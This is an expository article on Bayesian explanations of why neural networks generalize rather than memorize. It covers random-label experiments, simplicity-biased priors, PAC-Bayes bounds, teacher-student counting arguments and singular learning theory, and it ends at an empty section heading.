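# Bayesian accounts of whether a neural network memorizes or generalizes

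## Bayesian inference and the choice between memorizing and generalizing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs labeled with what they show. The aim is generalization, which means producing correct outputs for cases outside the training set. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, in which case many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well. Generalizing solutions are settings that capture the rule behind the examples and so work on new cases, while memorizing solutions store the training data and fail on other cases.

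Bayesian accounts try to explain whether training finds a solution that memorizes or one that generalizes. In these accounts, a network's architecture (the arrangement of its units and connections) fixes a prior, which gives each function the network could compute a probability before training. The training data rule out the functions that do not fit them, and training picks among the rest roughly according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. David MacKay and Radford Neal were working on Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s, but much of the research on memorizing and generalizing responds to a 2016 experiment.

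### The random-label puzzle

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the training labels with random ones. Although no relation between picture and label remained, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% on the training set, only slightly faster, and scored 85.75% on new images.

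This result was awkward for the textbook explanation of generalization. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reconstruct it in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and test error when the available functions form a sufficiently limited class. If a model fits the given labels but could not have fitted arbitrary ones, it has probably found a real pattern. This reasoning does not apply to the Inception network, which could have fitted arbitrary labels. In the scrambled runs, gradient-based training reached badly behaved functions, so we can't rescue the explanation by assuming that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the network can express. Explicit penalties on complexity don't account for most of the generalization either. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large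 weights, test accuracy on the true labels moved from 85.75% to 86.03%.

Solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly also exist when the labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR10 images, at 3,072 numbers per image, that is 123,072 weights. Some setting of those weights gives the right label on every training image and a wrong one on every test image. Its training error is zero, the same as that of a network that fits the training data and generalizes well. Something in the architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure must therefore determine which function a network ends up with.

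### Functions, priors and posteriors

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that falls as the network's outputs approach the correct ones. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the updates noisy. Because the starting weights and the batches are random, two runs on the same data end at different weights, and often at different functions.

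Here, a function is a complete assignment of outputs to inputs, so two settings of the weights that always give the same outputs count as one function. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) keep the number of functions finite by considering only the labels a network gives to a fixed set of training and test inputs.

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. It measures how much of the space of weights belongs to f, with each part of that space counted according to the distribution that supplies the random weights. The likelihood, P(S|f), is 1 if f gives the correct label on every example in the training set S, and 0 if it misses any. The marginal likelihood, P(S), adds up P(f) over all the functions that fit. That sum is also the probability that a randomly drawn network would fit the whole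 training set by luck. Bayes' rule combines the three into the posterior over functions:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

When the likelihood can only be 0 or 1, this formula gives zero probability to every function that misses a training example and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Rescaling preserves their relative probabilities, so among interpolating networks, those that fit every training example, any preference in the posterior for one function over another comes entirely from the prior.

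Posterior odds, the ratio of the posterior probabilities of two solutions, are often easier to work with because P(S) cancels. The odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior ratio.

### An example with 128 inputs

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that take seven binary digits as input and output yes or no. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. The system is small enough that we can do a Bayesian calculation by hand if we replace the network's real prior with a much cruder one.

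Suppose one simple rule, say "yes whenever the first digit is 1", has a prior probability of 2^-20, about one in a million, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over all 2^128 functions. We then observe m labels, all of which agree with the rule. The rule keeps its full 2^-20. A function picked evenly from the rest matches each label with probability one half, so only a fraction 2^-m of the remaining probability is left. The odds of the rule against everything else are therefore about 2^-20 / 2^-m = 2^(m-20).

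| Labels seen (m) | Odds of the rule against the rest | Chance that an unseen label follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to about 1,000,000 | 50.00005% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 50.05% |
| 20 | even | 75% |
| 30 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.95% |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^13 to 1 | almost exactly 100% |

Each label that agrees with the rule doubles the odds of the rule over memorization, so twenty labels cancel the rule's initial disadvantage. After 10 labels (m = 10), the learner fits all the training data but can predict almost nothing about the unseen labels. At m = 64, half the inputs are still unseen, but the learner predicts their labels with near certainty.

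Even before any labels are seen, the rule is about 2^108 times more probable than any other single function on the list. But at m = 10, about 2^118 memorizing solutions also fit the labels, and together they are more probable than the rule. A learner that takes the single most probable function would therefore choose the rule after one label or none, while a learner that draws a function at random from the posterior at m = 10 would get a memorizing solution 1,024 times out of 1,025.

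Without the 2^-20 prior, the learner would not generalize at all. If every function had the same prior, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) would remain after 64 labels, and exactly half of them would output yes on any unseen input. After 127 of the 128 labels, two functions would remain, and they would give different outputs for the last input. Mingard and colleagues included such an unbiased learner in their comparison, and it did no better than chance.

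The lopsided prior also reproduces the random-label result. A set of 64 random labels will almost certainly contradict the rule on at least one input, which eliminates the rule. Some of the evenly weighted functions still fit the labels, but predictions on new inputs fall to chance. The same prior can therefore generalize from orderly labels and fit noise. The marginal likelihood is about 2^-20 for 64 labels that follow the rule and 2^-64 for 64 labels that do not.

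*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) applies this argument to real images. It distinguishes a model's support, the range of datasets the model can fit, from its inductive bias, the way its prior divides probability among those datasets. In this account, a good model can fit a wide range of datasets, including noise, but puts most of its probability on structured ones. As evidence, the paper uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution placed directly on functions without a network, in a version that favors smooth functions. The process fitted randomly labeled CIFAR10 images perfectly and reached 10.4% accuracy on new images. With true labels, it reached 54.3%. Wilson and Izmailov say this exactly reproduces the puzzle of networks that can fit random labels yet generalize from true ones. That slightly overstates the match,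 because with true labels the process reached only 72.8% accuracy on its own training set. A second result is more directly relevant to the Bayesian account: the estimated marginal likelihood of both the Gaussian process and a neural network fell as more labels were corrupted.

One objection is that this generalization depends on the prior matching the data. In the example, the rule generalizes from 64 labels because the labels came from the rule. If they had come from one of the 2^128 unfavored functions, the same prior would not have helped. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection against Wilson and Izmailov, among others. Classical theory ties the size of a class of functions to the generalization gap, but they know of no theorem that similarly ties the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data. The preference for certain functions is therefore a substantive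 assumption about the data that needs to be defended, even though calling those functions "simple" makes it sound like Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simpler hypotheses.

This seems right as a criticism of complete explanations of generalization, but it leaves a narrower question open. When researchers draw random weights and look at which functions result, they find a simplicity bias, a tendency toward functions with short descriptions. Experiments can test whether training follows the posterior built on the prior that these draws define, regardless of why that prior suits photographs.

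### Storing examples and storing tasks

In the experiments so far, a memorizing network stores individual examples, such as a picture and its label. A second line of research uses "memorizing" in a different sense. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the network design behind current language models, on mixtures of small tasks. In one setting, each task is an urn with several types of ball in fixed proportions. The transformer receives a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and has to predict the next. Training uses a limited number of urns, called the task diversity.

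The memorizing predictor stores the training urns, works out which of them probably produced the sequence, and predicts from their known proportions. The generalizing predictor counts the balls drawn so far and predicts from the counts, which works for any urn. The memorizing predictor stores tasks. It cannot be storing sequences, at least when every training step draws fresh sequences and none repeats. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes this design for its own experiments on such mixtures.

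More data favors generalizing over one kind of memorizing, but not always over the other. In the 128-input example, the rule and the memorizing functions fit the training labels equally well, so the likelihood doesn't favor either. More labels help the rule by eliminating some of the memorizing functions. In the urn setting, the memorizing predictor almost always has the lower loss on the training urns because it uses information about those specific urns, so the likelihood favors it. The prior favors the generalizing predictor, which is less complex, but longer training on the same urns shifts the odds toward memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues use this to explain transience, in which a memorizing solution replaces a generalizing one later in training.

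### Three claims that go by the name Bayesian

Researchers who call neural network training Bayesian may mean that repeated training runs draw samples from a distribution over functions, that training selects regions of weight space, or that a single network averages two predictors. A result about one of these claims may not apply to the others.

The optimizer distribution, P_SGD(f|S), is how often training ends at each function when the same architecture is trained thousands of times from fresh random weights. The claim is that it approximately equals the Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S). *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported an early version of this claim for two variants of SGD, along with possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues tested the claim in 2020 on image and text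 data. In the 128-input example, it predicts that about one run in a thousand ends at the rule after 10 labels, and about half do after 20. If most runs found the rule after 10 labels, the claim would be false, and SGD would be adding a strong bias of its own. Such a network would generalize better than the posterior does, so good test accuracy is not evidence for the claim, and testing it requires comparing the frequencies. If changing the optimizer while keeping the architecture and its prior fixed changed the frequencies by large factors, that would also count against the claim.

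One Bayesian account claims that training reaches basins, regions of weights around a low point of the loss, in proportion to their posterior mass. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) contains the underlying mathematics. If one samples weights from the posterior, the chance of landing in a given basin is proportional to the posterior integrated over that basin, so a broad basin can be more likely than a narrow one with a lower minimum. For this to apply to training, SGD must behave like a posterior sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) argues that SGD with a suitably chosen constant step size can approximately sample from the posterior near a single optimum. It is harder to explain why SGD ends up in one basin rather than a distant one.

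Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compare regions by free energy, the negative logarithm of a region's posterior mass before normalization. The region with the lowest free energy therefore has the most posterior mass. They propose that when a small network jumps from one configuration to another during training, a corresponding shift of posterior mass, driven by the amount of data, underlies the jump. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes a similar approach to grokking, generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. The claim that training moves toward regions the posterior favors would be weakened if training never entered a region that holds nearly all the posterior mass, or if it jumped toward a region that the posterior doesn't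 favor at any amount of data.

Many separate regions of parameter space may compute the same function, so SGD could arrive at each function with the right frequency across runs while visiting only a few of those regions.

Wurgaft and colleagues propose that, at any point in training, a single transformer's prediction is an average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This differs most from the account based on run frequencies when the odds are even. After 20 labels in the 128-input example, half the runs would learn the rule and the other half would learn memorizing solutions under posterior sampling. Under posterior averaging, every run would give the rule's label a probability of 75%.

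This account would be refuted if the transformer produced outputs that no weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors could match. It would also be refuted if the weights did not track the predictors' loss and complexity as training length and task diversity varied. Wurgaft and colleagues fit three free parameters to the transformer's own outputs, so the informative tests compare the account's predictions with the transformer's outputs under training conditions left out of the fit.

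Even when a network's average predictions closely match a Bayesian model's, they don't show which posterior the network has. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem in two unknown coefficients. After one observation, two different priors lead to posteriors with the same average, (0.5, 0.5), and so to the same average prediction for a new input. One posterior puts the new output near a single value, while the other splits the probability between two separate values. To estimate the network's implicit posterior, Aswadi and colleagues have the transformer generate many long continuations of a prompt and compute the task that each one implies. The distribution of those tasks approximates the posterior. On urns, linear regression and Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before), they still found a shift from memorizing to generalizing as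 task diversity rose.

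## Why randomly drawn weights favor simple functions

A network's architecture and the distribution of its random weights determine the prior over functions. This distribution usually treats all the weights in a layer alike. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* uses the term "parameter-function map" for the map from each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with it. For the Bayesian account to work, this map must give simple functions much larger shares of the weight settings than it gives other functions.

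Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, show how this can happen with an example that involves no network. Suppose a string of bits describes each function, every description finishes with the marker "END", and anything after the marker has no effect. If a fair coin flip sets each bit of a very long string, a function with a 30-bit description comes up whenever the first 30 bits match that description, which has probability 2^-30. A function with a 100-bit description comes up with probability 2^-100. All complete strings are equally likely, but the first function is 2^70 times as probable as the second because its description leaves more bits free to take any value.

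The bias toward short descriptions depends on the free bits after the end marker. If we draw evenly from only the valid descriptions, each stopping at its marker, then every description is equally likely regardless of length, even though the available functions are the same. In a neural network, weights that don't affect the output correspond to the free bits.

### A ceiling set by description length

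The general version of this argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute it exactly, so researchers substitute an approximation, K(f). Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a bound for maps from inputs to outputs of many kinds, and *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* applies it to networks:

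P(f) ≤ 2^(-aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound has five conditions. The map must be simple compared with its typical outputs, which holds for networks because a short program can read a list of weights and evaluate the resulting network. There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that outputs can differ in probability, and the number of outputs must be large. The map must be nonlinear. It must also not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to any practical measure even when a short program generates them. The first four conditions are easy to accept for an overparameterized network. Support for the fifth is mainly empirical, because the researchers found no functions that were both complex and highly probable.

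The bound is only an upper limit, and a simple function's probability can fall far below it. It also doesn't prove that networks are biased, since a nearly uniform prior can satisfy it too. It only constrains the form a bias can take if there is one. Simplicity bias has been proved in particular cases, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites such results for wide random networks on binary inputs. Measuring the bias in a given network requires drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appears.

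### Counting the functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The largest sample contained 10^10 random settings of the weights. When the researchers ranked the resulting functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies followed a simple law with no adjustable constants:

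P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

Here r is the function's rank. The logarithm is about 88.7, so the law gives the top-ranked function a probability of about 1.1%, compared with 3 × 10^-39 under an even prior. If the law holds all the way down the ranking, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because 10^10 draws cover only about the first ten orders of magnitude. Switching the weights from a Gaussian to a uniform distribution, or changing their variance, had little effect on the curve.

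The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, meaning that their strings of 128 outputs were regular enough to compress well. A function's probability also correlated with other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for it. When the researchers trained the network on target functions of varying complexity, its error on unseen inputs rose with the target's complexity. It generalized badly on random targets, as one would expect from a prior that favors simple functions.

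Direct counting soon stops working as networks and datasets grow. A thousand images have 2^1000 possible two-class labelings, and no feasible sample would contain the same one twice. The researchers instead drew 250 random sets of weights for a four-layer convolutional network, used each set to label 1,000 CIFAR10 images, and estimated the probability of each labeling indirectly. More complex labelings were less probable, with complexity this time measured by how many images lie close to a boundary between labels.

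Not every random network has this bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that it weakens when they move networks toward a "chaotic" regime, in which small changes to an input can greatly alter the output. They also found that generalization gets worse as the bias weakens.

### Infinitely wide networks

The indirect estimate relies on the neural network Gaussian process, the exact prior of an infinitely wide random network. The connection between random networks and Gaussian processes dates back to the early work on Bayesian networks. Each output of a network is a sum of contributions from the last hidden layer, each multiplied by its own random weight. As the layer widens, the sum has more and more terms, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian. The same is true of the outputs for several inputs taken together. For inputs x_1 to x_n, the probability density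 of the outputs y = (y_1, ..., y_n) is proportional to

exp(-½ yᵀ K⁻¹ y)

The entry K_ij of the matrix K is the covariance of the outputs for inputs i and j, which measures how strongly they vary together. It can be computed from the architecture and the variance of the weights, without drawing any networks. When K_ij is high, most random networks give inputs i and j similar outputs. The prior therefore favors labelings that give similar images the same label.

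For a yes-or-no task, the label is the sign of the output, so the probability of a set of labels is the share of this Gaussian in which every output's sign matches its label. No simple formula gives that share, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a standard approximation.

They tested the infinite-width assumption on ten images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by drawing 10^7 random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units. The frequencies of the labelings agreed extremely well with those from the Gaussian process. However, ten images have only 1,024 possible labelings, so this test is weak evidence about larger sets. With 1,000 images, they could only compare two approximations to the Gaussian process with each other. The logarithms of the probabilities differed by less than about 10%, but the probabilities could still differ by many orders of magnitude.

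### An error bound from the marginal likelihood

With an estimate of P(S), the prior probability of the training labels, one can bound the error on new data. PAC-Bayes theorems limit the expected error of a function drawn at random from some distribution, according to how far that distribution has moved from a prior fixed before the data arrived. For a draw from the posterior over functions that fit all n training examples, the limit is

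-ln(1 - ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n - 1)

where ε is the expected error on new cases. The inequality holds for all but a fraction δ of possible training sets.

Let P(S) be the probability that a random network produces all the training labels. If the prior treats 10,000 binary labels like 10,000 fair coin flips, then P(S) = 2^-10,000, or about 10^-3010, and the bound on the error is about 50%, no better than guessing. A bound of 13.4% requires P(S) to be about 10^-620. A random network would still never produce these labels in practice, but it would be about 10^2390 times as likely to produce them as coin flips would.

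Valle-Pérez and colleagues obtained the value of 13.4%. They trained networks on 10,000 images from each of three datasets, with the ten classes merged into two, and computed the bound from the corresponding Gaussian process. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

| Dataset | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
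|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are loose, and for CIFAR10 they are close to useless, since guessing would give 50% error. But they do separate CIFAR10 from the two easier datasets. When the researchers replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, the bound rose along with the error, while the marginal likelihood fell by many orders of magnitude. The prior gave very little probability to the labels that these networks could only memorize.

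The bounds depend, though, on the variance the researchers chose for the weights of the Gaussian process. With a different value, the fully connected network's bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, even though its actual error is lower on MNIST. When they used the variance measured in networks after training, which was about ten times smaller, the bounds exceeded 50% at every level of label noise. The variance of trained weights may be a poor guide to the right prior, but the researchers also considered that SGD might have a helpful bias of its own.

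The theorem covers draws from the posterior, so applying it to trained networks requires assuming that SGD samples the weights that fit the training data roughly evenly. Valle-Pérez and colleagues made a first check of this assumption on the seven-input network. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error, so they used the common optimizer Adam and a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. The frequencies with which these optimizers found individual functions were close to the Gaussian process estimates, with some scatter, but lowering the variance made the match significantly worse.

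### Guess and Check

A different line of work avoids Gaussian processes and proves results about networks of finite size. It uses a procedure called Guess and Check, which draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training set, and starts again unless the network gets every example right. Each draw comes from the prior, and the procedure discards exactly the functions with zero posterior probability, so the first network that passes is an exact sample from P_B(f|S). This takes 1/P(S) draws on average, so researchers can run it only on very small training sets, but it is easy to analyze.

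Suppose a function generated the labels, and a randomly drawn network computes it with probability p. Buzaglo and colleagues imagine writing down the sequence of random networks before looking at the data. The true function first appears after about 1/p draws on average. Guess and Check stops there at the latest, because the true function fits any training set. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p functions that the data did not influence.

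Classical learning theory handles a short list easily. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases gets n random examples right with probability (1 - ε)^n, which is at most e^(-εn). The chance that any such bad function on the list passes the test is at most about e^(-εn)/p. This becomes small once εn is larger than ln(1/p), so the error of the network that passes is about

ln(1/p) / n

If p = 2^-1000 and n = 10,000, then ln(2^1000) is 693, which gives an error of about 7%. The exact theorem adds 3 ln(2/δ) to the numerator, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For δ = 5%, this adds 11, which leaves the error at about 7%. The number of weights does not appear in the calculation. Drawing the true function itself would take about 10^301 attempts, so this search is infeasible, but the guarantee applies to the posterior however it is sampled.

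Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the share of weights that generalize badly among those that fit the training data. With the same p and n, networks with an error of 10% or more make up less than about 10^-22 of the posterior for nearly every training set. For targets with a large enough p, this proves the volume hypothesis, the claim that weights that generalize well fill most of the space of weights that fit.

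*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) argues that this hypothesis is better treated as a consequence of simplicity bias than as an explanation in its own right. Whether a network "generalizes well" depends on the target and on the new cases that arrive, so the volumes and the training set alone can't determine it. The prior over functions, by contrast, is well defined before anyone picks a target. This seems right, and it means someone still has to show that p is large for the targets that matter.

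### Small networks inside large ones

Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a small network, the teacher, generated the labels. They then count how often a larger network with randomly drawn weights, the student, computes the same function. Each weight can take only Q values, one of which is zero.

Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have 100 inputs, one hidden layer and one output. The teacher has 5 hidden units and the student has 1,000. The student matches the teacher if 5 of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the other 995 don't affect the output. Copying fixes 500 incoming weights and 5 outgoing ones. Those 995 units have no effect if their outgoing weights are all zero, and their 99,500 incoming weights can then have any value.

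So only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights have to match particular values for it to compute the teacher's function. If each weight takes one of 4 values, a random draw gets all 1,500 right with probability 4^-1500, or 2^-3000, and the other 99,500 weights can take any of their 4^99,500 settings without changing the function. With 100,000 training examples, the error of a posterior sample is at most about 2%. A bound that counted all the student's weights would be 140%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

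In deeper networks, many more weights must be zero, because every unit that copies one of the teacher's must also ignore all the silent units in the layer below. The network needs far fewer zeros if each unit has its own scaling factor, as in batch normalization and other common designs, because setting that factor to zero switches off the whole unit, whatever its other weights are. The required number of examples then grows with the size of the teacher plus the number of units in the student, instead of with the number of weights in the student.

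The argument's weak point is its assumption that a small enough teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the actual error of ResNet18, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large photo collection. For an error of 30%, the teacher could have one eighth of ResNet18's channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. A network of that size can compute complicated functions, but nobody knows whether a teacher that small exists for ImageNet. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a preference for simple functions is an assumption about the data. The theorem makes this assumption explicit by requiring that the data come from a function that a small network can compute.

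### Noisy labels

If some training labels are wrong, the teacher no longer fits the training set, and any network that does must memorize the errors. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved how posterior samples behave in this case for networks where each connection weight is 0 or 1, in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*.

A network can fit the noisy labels by combining two parts. One computes the teacher's function, and the other stores which labels are wrong. Two further layers flip the teacher's output on the stored examples. The storage takes about H(ε) weights per training example, where ε is now the fraction of wrong labels and H(ε) is the entropy of the noise in bits. For 10,000 examples with 10% of the labels wrong, H is 0.47, so about 4,700 weights are enough to leading order. Storing 10,000 arbitrary labels would take 10,000 bits. Using the teacher's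 function therefore makes the description much shorter, even including the record of wrong labels, and this makes such networks common enough among the ones that fit.

When labeling errors occur at rate ε, independently of the inputs, the expected error of a posterior sample approaches 2ε(1 - ε), measured against labels with the same noise. For 10% noise, that is 18%. Measured against the correct labels, the error is about 10%, so the network is wrong on new cases about as often as its training labels were. Harel and colleagues call this tempered overfitting, because the memorized errors harm generalization without destroying it. At moderate noise, a typical posterior sample both memorizes and generalizes. As the noise approaches 50%, the expected error also approaches 50%, which matches the random-label experiments.

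The theorem requires at least 16 layers and layer widths above about n^(3/4), which the paper acknowledges may be impractical for real datasets.

### Continuous weights

Real weights are nearly continuous, and the counting argument fails for continuous weights. A continuous random weight has zero probability of exactly equaling a given number, so p would also be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues give a version for continuous weights, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer and assumes that the training examples are at least a minimum distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the result to ReLU networks of any depth.

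A large network can copy the teacher approximately instead of exactly. Each copied weight can lie anywhere in a small interval around the teacher's value. The surplus units get strongly negative biases (constants added to a unit's input), which keep their outputs at zero, so the weights leading out of them can take any value in the allowed range. The resulting set of large networks has positive volume, and all of them compute nearly the same function. The volume depends on the teacher's stability, meaning how little its output changes when its weights change slightly. In general, the bound on this change can worsen exponentially with the teacher's depth.

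For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a network of width W and depth D, a random network that fits n training examples has error at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. Error here means the probability of missing the correct output by more than a set tolerance. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, considerably less than the large network's roughly 10 million weights. The bound still grows in proportion to the width of the large network.

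Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to alter m of the training labels by a bounded amount. To show that enough fitting networks exist, they give the teacher an extra component that adds a narrow spike to its output at each altered example. The bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. If the adversary alters a fixed fraction ε of the labels, the error bound stays at least on the order of Wε, however many examples there are. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of the labels altered, the bound exceeds 100%. The guarantee also holds only over a range of training set sizes, and eventually gets worse as n grows. This result is much weaker than Harel and colleagues', but it covers more realistic networks and worse corruption.

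Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove a stronger result for labels without noise. It covers networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, but not ReLUs. Roughly, each training example removes one dimension from the set of weights that fit. A random fitting network has exactly zero error, with probability one, once the number of examples exceeds the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of weights that compute exactly the teacher's function. If only one setting of the weights computes that function, this takes one more example than there are weights. Redundancy again reduces the amount of data required.

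### When width removes the bias

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that posterior samples sometimes fail to generalize even when the target is simple. The setting is matrix factorization, in which the learner has to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The learner builds its answer by multiplying several matrices of weights, like the layers of a network. The hidden matrix is simple because it has low rank. For example, a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one has 25 entries but only 9 degrees of freedom.

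Their first theorem shows that Guess and Check does worse as the layers get wider, until its result is no better than a random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, its advantage over such a draw shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. Gradient descent still succeeds. An earlier theorem guarantees this for a two-layer version without nonlinear units, if the starting weights are small and the measurements are suitable.

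The proof uses the same infinite-width limit as the neural network Gaussian process. In this problem, the entries of the product become independent Gaussian numbers in the limit. Conditioning on the measured sums therefore gives the learner no information about anything they leave out. With photographs, the limit preserves covariances between the outputs for similar images, so the learner can still generalize. Whether an infinitely wide network's prior is useful may thus depend on the task.

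Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied together, one direction dominates and the product gets close to rank one, so the prior concentrates on simple matrices. In the second theorem, if the hidden matrix has rank one, the probability that Guess and Check fails to generalize falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the depth.

Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Guess and Check did worse as width increased and better as depth increased, while gradient descent did well throughout, though less so with one type of nonlinear unit. The theorems can't simply be combined to predict what happens in a network that is both wide and deep, because the second rescales the weights to keep their product a fixed size and the first does not. The first theorem also fixes in advance how closely the network must fit the data, so it doesn't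 rule out that Guess and Check would succeed at any given width if the tolerance were strict enough.

This is consistent with the result of Buzaglo and colleagues, whose bound increases with the student's width. The increase is easy to overlook when the training set is large. If the student in the earlier example had 100,000 hidden units instead of 1,000, the bound at 100,000 examples would rise from 2% to about 139%.

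Alexander and colleagues' first theorem also shows that results about posterior samples don't necessarily hold for trained networks, because in its setting the posterior generalizes badly and gradient descent generalizes well. Gradient descent could also generalize badly where the posterior generalizes well. Buzaglo and colleagues note that an algorithm that did this would have to land in an exponentially small part of the weights that fit the data, but no theorem here rules that out, because none describes the path gradient descent takes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats the assumption that training samples exactly from the posterior as a useful starting point, but "likely false for real-world neural networks".

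## How a posterior weighs a simple solution against a more accurate one

If every function that misfits a training example is ruled out, the relative posterior probabilities of the remaining functions depend only on the prior. But most networks train on a graded loss, where one solution can fit the data slightly better than another, so the posterior depends on both accuracy and simplicity. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, gives a formula for this trade-off when the dataset is large.

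### The free energy of a region

Let L(w) be the average loss per training example at weights w, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. The likelihood of n examples is then exp(-nL(w)). Multiplying this by the prior density φ(w) and adding up over a region U of weights gives the region's posterior mass before normalization:

Z(U) = ∫_U exp(-nL(w)) φ(w) dw

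The free energy of a region U is F = -log Z(U), using natural logarithms throughout. If one region's free energy is 1 lower than another's, its posterior probability is e (about 2.7) times as large.

Suppose the lowest loss in the region is L. Weights with a loss of L + ε have a likelihood exp(-nε) times that of the best weights. This factor is negligible once ε is several times larger than 1/n, so Z(U) is roughly exp(-nL) multiplied by the volume of weights whose loss is within about 1/n of L.

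In classical statistics, the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl. With a single weight and an excess loss of w², the excess stays below ε for w between -√ε and √ε, an interval whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2). With d weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Setting ε to 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

plus a constant that depends on the prior and the curvature of the bowl. Each parameter adds half of log n to the free energy, the same penalty as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

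Neural networks break the assumption of a bowl, because the loss is flat along any weight that doesn't affect the output. The volume of good weights therefore shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens. Watanabe showed that the volume still follows a power law, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Near a minimum, it is proportional to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The free energy becomes

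F ≈ nL + λ log n

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two losses that each have two weights. For w₁² + w₂², an ordinary bowl, λ is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is 1/4. If the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the volume of good weights shrinks by the same factor for the first loss but only by a factor of about 10 for the second. A parameter count would treat the two models as equally complex.

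The coefficient is a property of a particular solution on a particular data distribution, not of the architecture. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves it unchanged. Common measures of flatness based on the curvature of the loss can change, so rewriting the same network in different variables can make a solution look flatter or sharper.

### Estimating the coefficient

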